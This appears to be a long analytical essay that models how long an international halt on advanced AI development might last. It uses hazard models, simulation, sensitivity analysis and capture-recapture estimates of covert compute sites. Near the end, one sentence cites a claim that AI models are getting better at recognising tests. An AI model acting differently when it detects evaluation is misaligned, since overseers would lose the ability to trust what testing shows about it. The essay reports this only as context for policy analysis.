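All of these results use a single value for each input, though none of the inputs is known that precisely. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) shows how badly single values can mislead. In its toy example, the chance that a star hosts a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would almost certainly contain civilisations. But if each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, there is a 21% chance that the galaxy is empty.

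A Monte Carlo simulation of a moratorium would go as follows:

1. Choose a range for each uncertain input and say how likely the values within it are. A lognormal distribution suits starting hazards, which could easily be several times too high or too low.
2. Draw one value for each input at random. If one factor affects several inputs, draw it once and use it for all of them. For example, the yearly fall in cost affects both states and small actors.
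3. Calculate the cumulative hazard for each cause up to years 20 and 40, with a ceiling wherever there is a reason for one, and add the causes together.
4. Record e^(−H) for both years.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 10,000 times.
6. Average the recorded survival probabilities, and report how widely they vary.

The simulation doesn't need to include the breach itself, because e^(−H) already gives the probability of survival. If the exit date is uncertain, the simulation can draw it in step 2 and record survival up to that date.

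The last steps are to convert each draw's H to a survival probability and then average those probabilities. Averaging H first gives too low a figure for survival, because a few draws with a very large H dominate the average. An H of 50 raises that average far more than an H of 10, though both mean the moratorium is almost certain to fail.

This version is small enough to check by hand. Political exit has a hazard of 0.5%, 1% or 2% a year, and the two covert hazards both grow slowly, both moderately or both fast. All nine combinations are equally likely, and all the inputs are illustrative. The covert hazards start at the same values as before and have no ceilings. The table shows the chance that the moratorium lasts forty years.

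| Growth in covert hazards | Politics at 0.5% | Politics at 1% | Politics at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow (states 3%, small actors 10%) | 54% | 44% | 30% |
| Moderate (states 6%, small actors 15%) | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| Fast (states 9%, small actors 20%) | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Over forty years, the moratorium's average chance of survival is 21%, close to the 20% from the central values. The individual results run from under 1% to 54%, so reporting only the average would hide how widely they vary. Over twenty years, the average is 66% and the range is narrower, from 51% to 80%.

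Drawing the two growth rates separately would lower the average chance of surviving forty years to 16%, because at least one of the two covert hazards would then grow fast in five cases out of nine, compared with one in three when they move together. One fast-growing hazard is usually enough to end the moratorium.

### What uncertainty does to the average

Uncertainty about the level of the hazard raises average survival. Suppose that a forecaster trusts the shape of the three-cause example but thinks the total could be too high or too low by some common factor. If that factor follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/k, average survival is

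S(T) = (1 + H(T)/k)^(−k)

which is a special case of a formula in *A new paradigm of mortality modeling via individual vitality dynamics* (2024). With an H of 1.605, survival rises from 20% to 26% if the factor's standard deviation is 0.5, and to 38% if it is 1. As with an uncertain exit date, the lucky cases gain more than the unlucky ones lose.

Sotos appears to disagree, since he writes that spreading P around its mean would lower survival. He is right when actors' probabilities differ in known ways around a fixed average, though the effect is tiny when the probabilities are small. His point doesn't apply to a forecaster who is unsure what the average is.

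Uncertainty about the growth rate g can lower average survival, because H rises steeply with g. If small actors were the only danger and their hazard grew 15% a year, the halt would have a 58% chance of lasting forty years. If the growth rate is instead equally likely to be 10%, 15% or 20%, the chance falls to 51%.

The selection effect that makes old treaties look safer can also make a moratorium in the simulation seem to get safer with age. In the nine-case version, the average political hazard starts at 1.17% a year. If politics were the only danger, the average among the halts still running in year 40 would be 1.02%, even though no individual hazard had changed. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits the general result to Vaupel and Yashin, who showed in 1985 that when individual hazards are constant but differ, the average hazard among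 survivors falls over time.

The same selection effect can make the average hazard level off even when no individual draw has a ceiling. If every draw has a Gompertz hazard that grows forever, and the draws differ only in level, by a gamma-distributed factor, the average hazard among the survivors follows exactly the levelling-off formula above. So a flattening simulated hazard isn't enough to show that the danger has a limit. A ceiling belongs in step 3 only if something in the world would impose it, such as a shortage of capable firms.

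Allison and Herzog decided against random draws because, they argue, analysts don't have the data to specify the distributions with any confidence. They present separate scenarios rather than a single forecast. Their objection applies at least as strongly to AI, where nobody has observed even one covert project under a moratorium. Still, a government deciding whether to sign needs an overall probability, and it will probably weight the scenarios informally if the forecaster doesn't. A reasonable compromise is to publish the table of cases next to the average, so that readers who doubt the weights can apply their own.

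## Which inputs dominate the result

A forecaster can't study every input equally closely, so it helps to know which ones could change the estimate most. That depends on how sensitive the moratorium's chance of survival is to an input and how uncertain that input is.

In the Gompertz formula, the cumulative hazard H is proportional to the starting hazard h₀, so raising h₀ by a tenth raises H by a tenth over any period. The growth rate g is in the exponent, so its effect grows over time. With illustrative values of 1% for h₀ and 10% for g, raising g by a tenth, to 11%, raises H by 14% over twenty years and 36% over forty.

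For small changes, each 1% rise in g raises H by this many percent:

gT / (1 − e^(−gT)) − 1

The hazard's growth rate, g, matters more than its starting level once g × T exceeds about 1.6, where T is the length of the halt in years. That happens after about 16 years with 10% annual growth and 32 years with 5%.

Lowering the initial hazard, h₀, adds surprisingly little time if the hazard is growing. If h₀ is halved, the hazard reaches the original starting level after ln 2/g years, where g is the growth rate. At 10% annual growth, that is about seven years. A moratorium with half the initial hazard therefore takes 47 years to accumulate the risk that the other accumulates in 40. Halving the growth rate instead would extend the 40 years to 66.

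### Changing one input at a time

The simplest way to rank inputs is to move each between a low and a high value while holding the others at their central values. The next table does this for the three-cause example from the previous section. All the values are illustrative. The last column adds the ceilings used there, 1% a year for small actors and 1.6% for states.

| Input | Range | Surviving 20 years | Surviving 40 years | Surviving 40 years, with ceilings |
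| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political exit | 0.5% to 2% a year | 56–76% | 13–25% | 28–51% |
| States, starting hazard | 0.2% to 0.8% a year | 59–74% | 10–28% | 36–47% |
| States, growth | 3% to 9% a year | 64–72% | 8–29% | 39–45% |
| Small actors, starting hazard | 0.01% to 0.04% a year | 67–69% | 12–26% | 40–43% |
| Small actors, growth | 10% to 20% a year | 66–69% | 2–31% | 39–45% |
| **All inputs at central values** | | **68%** | **20%** | **41%** |

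Over twenty years, the result depends most on political exit because it is the largest hazard at the start. Over forty years without ceilings, the result depends most on the growth of the small-actor hazard, which has little effect in the first twenty years, and least on political exit.

If the covert hazards reach a ceiling, the forty-year ranking reverses. Political exit again has the widest range, and the growth rates barely matter. A forecaster should therefore find out whether anything would cap the danger from small actors before arguing over whether it grows by 10% or 20% a year.

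The ranking also depends on the range assumed for each input, and the range for politics may be too optimistic. The guesses quoted earlier for Plan A's deal, such as the 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years that Friedman cites, are equivalent to a 6% to 7% chance each year. With a political hazard of 6.5% a year, eliminating every covert project in the example would raise the moratorium's chance of lasting twenty years only from 23% to 27%.

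In Gan's model of a US-China pause, changing the cost of monitoring affects the result more than adding matched safety research does. The balance between the two countries also matters a great deal. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, deterring a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Variance-based sensitivity analysis

Changing one input at a time can't show how inputs work in combination. Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all of them together, as a Monte Carlo simulation does, and measures how much of the spread in the results comes from each. The basic measure, called a first-order Sobol index, is

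Var(E[S | xᵢ]) / Var(S)

where S is the chance of survival and xᵢ is one of the inputs. E[S | xᵢ] is the average survival for a given value of that input. If the average changes a lot as the input changes, learning the input's true value would remove much of the uncertainty.

The simulation in the previous section pairs each of three values for the political hazard with each of three for the growth of the covert hazards. That makes only nine cases, few enough to work out by hand which inputs dominate the result.

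| Source of the spread | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political hazard | 78% | 7% |
| Growth in covert hazards | 21% | 88% |
| Interaction between them | under 1% | 5% |

The interaction arises because, over forty years, politics makes a large difference to the chance of a breach when the covert hazards grow slowly and almost none when they grow fast.

These shares add up to 100% only if the inputs are independent. In the nine cases, the state and small-actor growth rates always move together, so either one can be worked out from the other. A program that treated them as separate inputs would assign the full 88% to each. It is better to treat them as one input, or to replace both with their common cause, such as the yearly fall in training costs.

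Correlation between the hazards changes the moratorium's average chance of survival as well as the ranking of inputs. If the political hazard is always high when the covert hazards grow fast, and low when they grow slowly, the average chance of lasting forty years rises from 21% to 25%, because the two dangers fall on the same cases and more of the other cases escape both. Cheaper training might produce this pattern by making governments afraid of one another. Strict inspections might do the opposite if they slowed covert projects but drove governments out of the moratorium, and the average would then fall to 17%.

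### Averaging over an unknown hazard

Suppose a moratorium's true hazard is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5% a year (both figures are illustrative). The chance of lasting forty years is 92% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one, so the forecast should be 53%, the average of the two. Averaging the rates first would instead give a hazard of 2.6% a year and a 35% chance of lasting forty years.

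If the moratorium survives for a while, the lower rate becomes more likely. Bayes' theorem multiplies each rate's starting probability by the chance of surviving that long at that rate.

| Years without a breach | Chance that the rate is 0.2% | Average hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 2.6% a year |
| 10 | 62% | 2.0% a year |
| 20 | 72% | 1.5% a year |
| 40 | 87% | 0.8% a year |

The average hazard falls by two-thirds even though neither rate changes. At each moment it falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rate, given what the forecaster knows by then, so the estimates of forecasters who start out less certain will fall faster.

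This is the selection effect from earlier, which demographers call frailty. James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard introduced the term in 1979 for differences in how vulnerable people of the same age are to death. In their model, each person's hazard is a shared curve multiplied by a personal factor z. If z starts with the gamma distribution used earlier (mean 1, variance 1/k), the survivors' average is

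1 / (1 + H/k)

where H is the cumulative hazard for someone with a z of 1. In the three-cause example, the hazard reaches 13.5% a year by year 40. If a forecaster thinks the whole curve could be too high or too low by such a factor, with k = 1, the expected hazard for a moratorium that had lasted until then would be only 5.2%.

The mix of survivors changes in a population of people, but with a single moratorium only the forecaster's knowledge changes. A government in year twenty is no safer than it was in year one, though it has better evidence about how safe it was all along.

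The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument in 1998 about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future benefits. At a discount rate of r, a benefit t years away is worth e^(−rt) of its full value, which is the same formula as survival at a constant hazard. Weitzman argued that someone unsure of r should average the discounted values rather than the rates. Over long periods the high rates add almost nothing to that average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate. In the example above, the constant hazard that would give the same survival is 1.6% a year over forty years, 0.9% over a hundred and 0.4% over four hundred.

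Weitzman's result holds only if the uncertainty lasts. If the hazard were redrawn every year with the same even odds, good and bad years would mostly cancel out and forty-year survival would be 36%. Redrawing it every eight years, perhaps with each new leader, would give 39%. The amount of compute a superintelligence needs is a lasting unknown, so it is right to average survival over its possible values. But the attitude of whoever governs in year thirty is partly a new draw, so a forecaster who treats it as fixed from the start will overestimate survival.

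The two-rate example also shows where reducing the risk would help most. Halving the hazard in the 5% case raises the average chance of survival from 53% to 65%, while eliminating the hazard in the 0.2% case raises that chance only to 57%. If the higher rate were 15% a year instead, halving it would add only two points, because the moratorium would still almost certainly fail in that case.

### The dispute over the leading input

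Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips determines whether verification succeeds, because it is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI needs less compute. They also point to low-bandwidth training methods, which would let a project spread its work over many sites or run on consumer chips. However, they rank only the technical problems and don't conclude that research should concentrate on detection, since other parts of enforcement may be easier to improve.

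Others stress restrictions on research, which affect how fast compute needs fall. Scher and colleagues include them in their draft. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement predicts that unrestricted researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants penalties for sharing such findings.

Another commenter there doubts that regulation like Plan A's could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because officials would be too slow and overloaded to judge each new method. This commenter would rather destroy chip factories, which governments can see and count.

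The result is very sensitive to this disagreement. Suppose that progress would be threefold a year without restrictions, that hardware stops improving, and that α, which links falling costs to the number of capable actors, is 0.5. If restrictions make progress two times slower, the number of capable actors grows 243-fold in twenty years, ignoring any cap on that number. If they make it six times slower, the number grows about sixfold.

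Restrictions would do less against governments. A third commenter points out that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's secret research, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could use it without the other knowing. A research ban might therefore slow the growth of the hazard from small actors much more than the hazard from states.

Gan and Forethought put more weight on how much compute accumulates during a pause. Forethought adds that dangerous algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies would publish their discoveries and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use, so a defector could adopt all the banned ones at once. If this view is right, the hazard of political exit shouldn't be constant. If it grows by an illustrative 5% a year in the three-cause example, forty-year survival falls from 20% to 8%,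 or from 41% to 17% with the ceilings on covert projects.

Astral Codex Ten ranks political collapse first, hidden compute second, and cheaper chips and algorithms third. Its ranking is for a deal that should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, and the sensitivity results above support putting politics first over that period. They don't support the same order for a forty-year halt unless the covert hazards level off.

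Friedman puts politics first for a more basic reason. Inspectors can establish whether a government broke a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Inspections also depend on trust in the original declarations, the monitoring equipment and the people who judge the evidence. He would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections, backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leader.

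The political risk of a breach could also fall with time. *plan a by ai 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, highlights the scenario's claim that agreements would become more stable once lie detection worked well on humans, because a leader planning to cheat would need an excuse for refusing a test. The commenter who wants to destroy chip factories expects both powers to be too afraid of AI to cheat. A critic replies that governments more afraid of AI would simply agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain an advantage by exceeding it. The commenter answers that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would benefit from breaking them. Fear probably lowers the hazard, but nobody knows by how much, or how long the fear would last if nothing went wrong.

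On the most reassuring view, small actors will never have enough compute to matter. A commenter on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden improvements in AI design that work far below frontier compute have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests the problem is hard. The commenter would worry more if something made such a discovery more likely, and suggests that advances in neuroscience might.

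A moratorium that waits for whole brain emulation would involve funding those advances. The record of failure also comes partly from years in which researchers could usually get better results by using more compute. A cap on compute would push some of them towards methods that need less. An illustrative 1% yearly chance of such a discovery compounds to 33% over forty years. The argument is therefore much stronger for a short halt than for a long one.

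Covert state projects might also be slow. In a scenario the AI Futures Project sketched in reply to a commenter, a covert project improves its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude between 2030 and 2040, or 1.26x to 1.58x a year. That is within the range of 1.1x to 2x suggested earlier for a well-enforced halt. By 2040 the project is a few years from fully automating AI research, and it might build superintelligence a few years after that. If so, covert state projects would add little to the hazard in the first decade but a great deal in the second.

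### Observations that would separate the views

Forecasters would need to measure the inputs directly, because years without a breach won't settle the dispute. In the nine-case simulation, twenty such years lower the probability of fast growth in the covert hazards only from 33% to 31%, since the fast and slow cases hardly differ until later.

Researchers could test the scale-dependence argument before a halt begins by training models of several sizes with old and new methods, including new training data, and comparing how much compute the new methods save. If the savings are as large for small models as for large ones, continued progress will help small actors. If the savings appear only in the large models, small actors will fall behind, and politics becomes the more important input even over forty years.

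Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether small sites are hard to find because of a physical limit or just because of the methods proposed so far. Governments could test detection by hiding clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents and timing how long inspectors take to find them. If inspectors regularly found the clusters of 1,000 within a month or two, falling compute needs would be much less dangerous.

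Research restrictions could be judged by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls once the ban is in force. A government laboratory could measure this each year by training small models with every method it knows, including any that investigators had seized. If the compute needed still fell by about 1.7x a year, the ban would have slowed the earlier trend of 3x a year by only a factor of two. A yearly fall of 1.2x would suggest that the ban was working, though secret discoveries could make the true figure higher.

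The timing of political trouble would help distinguish Gan's view from Friedman's. If Gan is right that accumulating compute undermines cooperation, freezing the supply of chips should reduce trouble between the two governments. If trouble instead followed elections or disputes over who benefits from the agreement, and continued under a freeze, the estimate would need a separate political hazard that does not depend on compute.

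Surviving a change of leader is, alone, only weak evidence that a halt has broad support. In the earlier example, where a halt either has broad support or divides the parties, surviving one change raises the probability of broad support from 50% to 52%, and surviving ten raises it to 70%. A forecaster would learn more from whether opposition parties campaign to leave the halt and whether legislatures keep funding inspections.

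## Common errors and revising the estimate during a halt

Most people who use a breach probability will get it from someone else. They can check much of it without building their own model, because a few simple errors can make the estimate several times too high or too low.

### Checking someone else's estimate

One common error is to add the yearly probabilities of a breach instead of multiplying the yearly probabilities of no breach. A 3% chance of breach every year for forty years adds up to 120%, which is impossible. The correct figure is 1 − 0.97^40, or 70%. The error is harder to spot over thirty years, when the sum is a believable 90% and the correct figure is 60%. If the stated risk divided by the number of years exactly equals the yearly probability, the forecaster has probably added. Reporting an expected number of breaches as a probability is the same kind of mistake.

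A more persuasive error is to conclude that no moratorium could last because so many actors could defect. The calculation behind this conclusion assumes that the actors decide independently and are all equally willing to cheat. Suppose that 1,000 actors could defect and that each has a 99.9% chance of complying in any given year. Under those assumptions, the chance that all of them comply is 0.999^1,000, or 37%, for one year and 0.999^20,000, or about two in a billion, for twenty years.

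Actors don't decide independently whether to defect, because they all face the same inspectors and penalties. Suppose there are 1,000 actors, and deterrence is equally likely to work, leaving each a yearly chance of defecting of 1 in 100,000, or to fail, leaving each a chance of 1 in 500. The average yearly chance is about 0.1%, and the chance that everyone complies for twenty years is 41%. Treating the decisions as independent at that average rate would put the chance at about 2 in a billion.

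The result also changes if some actors are more willing to defect than others. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 actors would ever try, each with a 10% chance of trying in a given year. That is still one expected attempt in the first year, but if the authorities jail anyone they catch, each actor gets only one try. The ten would make about nine attempts in twenty years, compared with twenty if the risk were spread over all 1,000. If inspectors stop 90% of attempts, the chance that none succeeds is 40% with the risk concentrated in ten actors and 14% with it spread over all 1,000.

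Some estimates wrongly assume that governments stop every project inspectors find. Once inspectors find a project, governments still have to agree that the evidence shows a violation, decide to act, and act effectively. If inspectors find 95% of projects in time and each of those three steps succeeds 90% of the time, governments stop only 69% of projects. The share that gets through rises from 5% to 31%, and the hazard rises sixfold. The response also depends on who is cheating, so an estimate should give a separate chance of response for each type of actor.

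Forecasters can also mistake a lack of discoveries for a lack of attempts. Suppose inspectors have found no covert projects in twenty years, and any project they missed has failed or is unfinished. By the rule of three, the rate of discovered projects is probably below 0.15 a year. The upper limit on the rate of attempts depends on what share of them inspectors detect.

| Chance of finding a project | Upper bound on attempts | Upper bound on missed projects |
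| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.17 a year | 0.02 a year |
| 50% | 0.30 a year | 0.15 a year |
| 20% | 0.75 a year | 0.60 a year |

With a 20% detection rate, inspectors could have missed twelve projects. The lack of discoveries is also evidence that the detection rate is low. Suppose a forecaster is confident that actors start 0.1 projects a year, but thinks the detection rate is equally likely to be 90% or 20%. After twenty years with no discoveries, the probability that the detection rate is 20% rises from 50% to 80%.

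A forecaster can also easily count the same risk under two causes. A government that leaves because it has caught a rival's secret project could appear under both covert projects and political exit. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% a year for the first and 2% for the second, and both figures include the same half a percentage point for these events. The total should be 2.5%, which gives the moratorium a 37% chance of lasting forty years. Simply adding the two figures gives 3% a year and lowers that chance to 30%. To catch this error, the forecaster can imagine specific breaches and check that each belongs under exactly one cause.

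Finally, as explained earlier, an estimate that extends past efficiency trends over several decades has assumed that the moratorium fails.

### Estimating what inspectors have missed

Once a halt is running, it produces evidence about its weaknesses. The miss rate is the hardest input to measure because undiscovered sites can't be counted directly. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed for counting animals, estimates the total number of sites from the overlap between two searches.

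Suppose, for illustration, that satellites find eight covert sites and informants reveal six, with four in common. The satellites found four of the informants' six sites, which suggests that they find about two-thirds of all sites. If eight is two-thirds of the total, there are twelve. In general,

total = (found by first channel × found by second channel) / found by both

which here is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The two channels found ten different sites between them, so they missed two. If they had only one site in common, the estimated total would be 48. They would have found 13 and missed 35, and their combined chance of detecting a site would be 27% instead of 83%.

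Such small counts leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if there were 26 sites, the channels would have at least four sites in common about 5% of the time, so a forecaster who sees an overlap of four can't rule out 16 missed sites.

Capture-recapture is well established in epidemiology. According to *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, a main reason for exploring it was that nobody knows what share of cases disease surveillance catches. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, note that it is the recommended method in Europe for estimating the number of problem drug users, who also have reasons to hide. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, applied a more advanced version to three lists of deaths in Gaza between October 2023 and June 2024. They estimated 59,441 deaths,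 about 26% more than the official count.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues list four assumptions behind the simple formula. The population must stay the same between searches, every member must be equally easy to find, the searches must be independent, and the lists must be matched correctly. A moratorium would probably violate the first, because inspectors would want to close a site as soon as they found it. The other channel could then no longer find it, so the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. Inspectors could leave the site running under watch for a few weeks, but that would use up part of the response window.

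Channels that share sources cause the opposite error. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that if appearing on one list makes a case more likely to appear on the other, the method underestimates the total. Suppose the informants' list included three of the four shared sites only because the satellite team had tipped off the people running the informants. That leaves five satellite sites as a fair test of the informants, who found one of them, or 20%. The informants also found two sites that the satellites had missed. If those two are 20% of what the satellites missed, the satellites missed ten, and adding the eight they found gives a total of 18. The channels together would have missed eight sites instead of two.

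Jones and colleagues call such cases "precaptured" and show how badly they can distort an estimate. They used three English lists from 2009–10, covering drug treatment, arrests for possession and probation, which together named 192,551 people. Courts and police often refer drug users to treatment, so the lists weren't independent. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing between models would have led to the highest figure, which experts consider infeasible.

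The French review recommends using at least three sources, because testing whether two are independent requires a third. The English case shows that three may not be enough. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares Norwegian registers, cites a warning that neither independence nor equal chances of capture can be tested directly. Epidemiologists usually have to work with lists that other people compiled, but inspectors could run two separate teams and ban them from sharing tips for part of each year. The ban would probably mean finding some sites later.

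Differences in visibility can make the estimate far too low. Suppose there are ten large covert sites and thirty small ones, and each channel independently finds 60% of the large sites and 2% of the small ones. On average, each channel would find about 6.6 sites, and about 3.6 of these would be found by both, so the formula would give a total of 12 when there are 40. The estimate could instead be too high if one channel mostly found large sites and the other mostly small ones. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances of capture may bias the total "in arbitrary ways".

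Estimating large and small sites separately would help with the large ones. For the small ones, each channel would find less than one site on average, and the two channels would almost never find the same one. Capture-recapture can't count sites that both channels almost always miss, and the most dangerous sites late in a halt may be among these.

### Planned tests and yearly indicators

Experts could reject the figure of 927,000 drug users because surveys and death records contradicted it. Inspectors would have no such outside check without the hidden test clusters suggested earlier. If they found five of ten test clusters and six real covert sites in the same period, there would probably be about twelve real sites in total. This method doesn't need two independent channels, but the test clusters must be as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult because a test can't easily imitate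 a government that threatens informants and turns inspectors away.

Showing that detection is very good would take many tests. If inspectors found nine out of ten clusters, their true miss rate could be from under 1% to 44% (95% interval). To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%, they would have to find 59 out of 59.

The sting operations that Scher proposes could also provide data. The share of researchers who accept a fake job offer is evidence about the attempt rate, and the share who report it is evidence about whistleblowing. If 40% reported such offers, a real project that approached ten people would have only a 0.6% chance of avoiding a report. That figure is too low, because people are probably more willing to report a stranger than a colleague or their own government.

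Several teams could also estimate the breakout time every year using the same method. They should compare the result with the time inspectors need to find a project plus the time governments need to stop it. If the breakout time starts at 36 months and shrinks by a sixth each year, and finding and stopping a project takes 12 months, the margin disappears after about six years. Any single estimate could be badly wrong, but a downward trend would give years of warning even if nobody had yet cheated.

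Much of that trend would come from reductions in the compute needed for training, which a government laboratory could track with the yearly measurements described earlier. If each measurement was typically off by a factor of 1.5, the laboratory would need about five years to distinguish a 1.2-fold yearly fall in compute from a 1.5-fold one. The results would have to be secret, because a list of the known methods that need the least compute would help anyone planning to cheat. The measurements would also miss methods known only to a covert project.

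Scher also proposes that outside experts test new AI models for signs of such methods. If models improved faster than the permitted compute and research could explain, that could justify an investigation, though it wouldn't prove a violation. But testing can't expose a project that keeps its models secret, and Scher notes that AI models are getting better at recognising tests.

The Gamma-Poisson update uses counts of breaches or attempts. Most of these indicators change the model's inputs instead, so the forecaster has to recalculate survival for the remaining years. In the earlier three-cause example, a moratorium that has lasted ten years has a 24% chance of lasting another thirty. If new evidence shows that the hazard from covert state projects is twice as high as the forecaster assumed, that chance falls to 13%.

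### Responding to a rising estimate

If the estimated risk rises, governments can lower the limits on compute, inspect more, or plan an exit.

Lower limits lengthen the breakout time, because a cheater has less permitted compute to start with. They also make enforcement more expensive, because more people own enough hardware to exceed the limits. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much electricity as a site with 100 H100-equivalents.

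The limits wouldn't need to cover household devices yet. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. It cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If the compute needed fell 1.3-fold a year, the 5% figure would fall to 0.01%, or very roughly a million devices, in about 24 years. Some criminals have secretly controlled more devices than that with malware. Astral Codex Ten's introduction to Plan A says that slowing the improvement of chips and algorithms would require fairly small sacrifices, but that stopping it completely could require authoritarian-seeming measures or slower economic growth.

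More inspection would mean more surveillance. Scher warns that governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could harm permitted work. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, so it makes sense to expand them first. Permanent inspectors have a precedent at American nuclear power plants, which have each had at least one since 1978. But placing two inspectors at every data centre above 0.1 megawatts would require 20,000 to 60,000 people.

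Strict inspections could drive a government out of the agreement, and this risk could outweigh their benefit. In the three-cause example, halving the hazard from state projects from year ten reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.31. An increase of about one percentage point a year in the chance of political exit would cancel this reduction.

In a planned exit, governments agree on when and how to resume AI development before the moratorium collapses. Astral Codex Ten favours having such a plan from the start, partly because a long delay leaves the world exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The main drawback is that development may resume before anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. Announcing a date also gives each side a reason to prepare secretly for a race. Holding down the stock of compute beforehand would slow that race. The AI Futures Project's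 follow-up post, *additional research for plan a*, suggests studying a version of the plan that relies more on limiting compute than on limiting algorithms, and says this version would also be easier to enforce.

The breach probability can help governments decide whether to stay in a halt or leave it early. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the halt lasts until its exit condition is met, 20% after an orderly early exit, and 40% after a sudden collapse. Staying is then safer if the halt has more than about a 57% chance of reaching its exit condition. If the mean wait for that condition is 30 years, and the annual rates of breach and of meeting the condition are constant, the breach rate has to be below 2.5% a year for staying to be safer.

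Governments shouldn't leave the moratorium because of one bad reading. If there were 20 covert sites and two channels found eight and six of them, the two lists would share at most one site 19% of the time. The simple formula would then estimate 48 sites if they shared one, and give no finite answer if they shared none. Governments can send extra inspectors home if a second test shows a false alarm, but they can't easily undo an exit once companies have started training new models.
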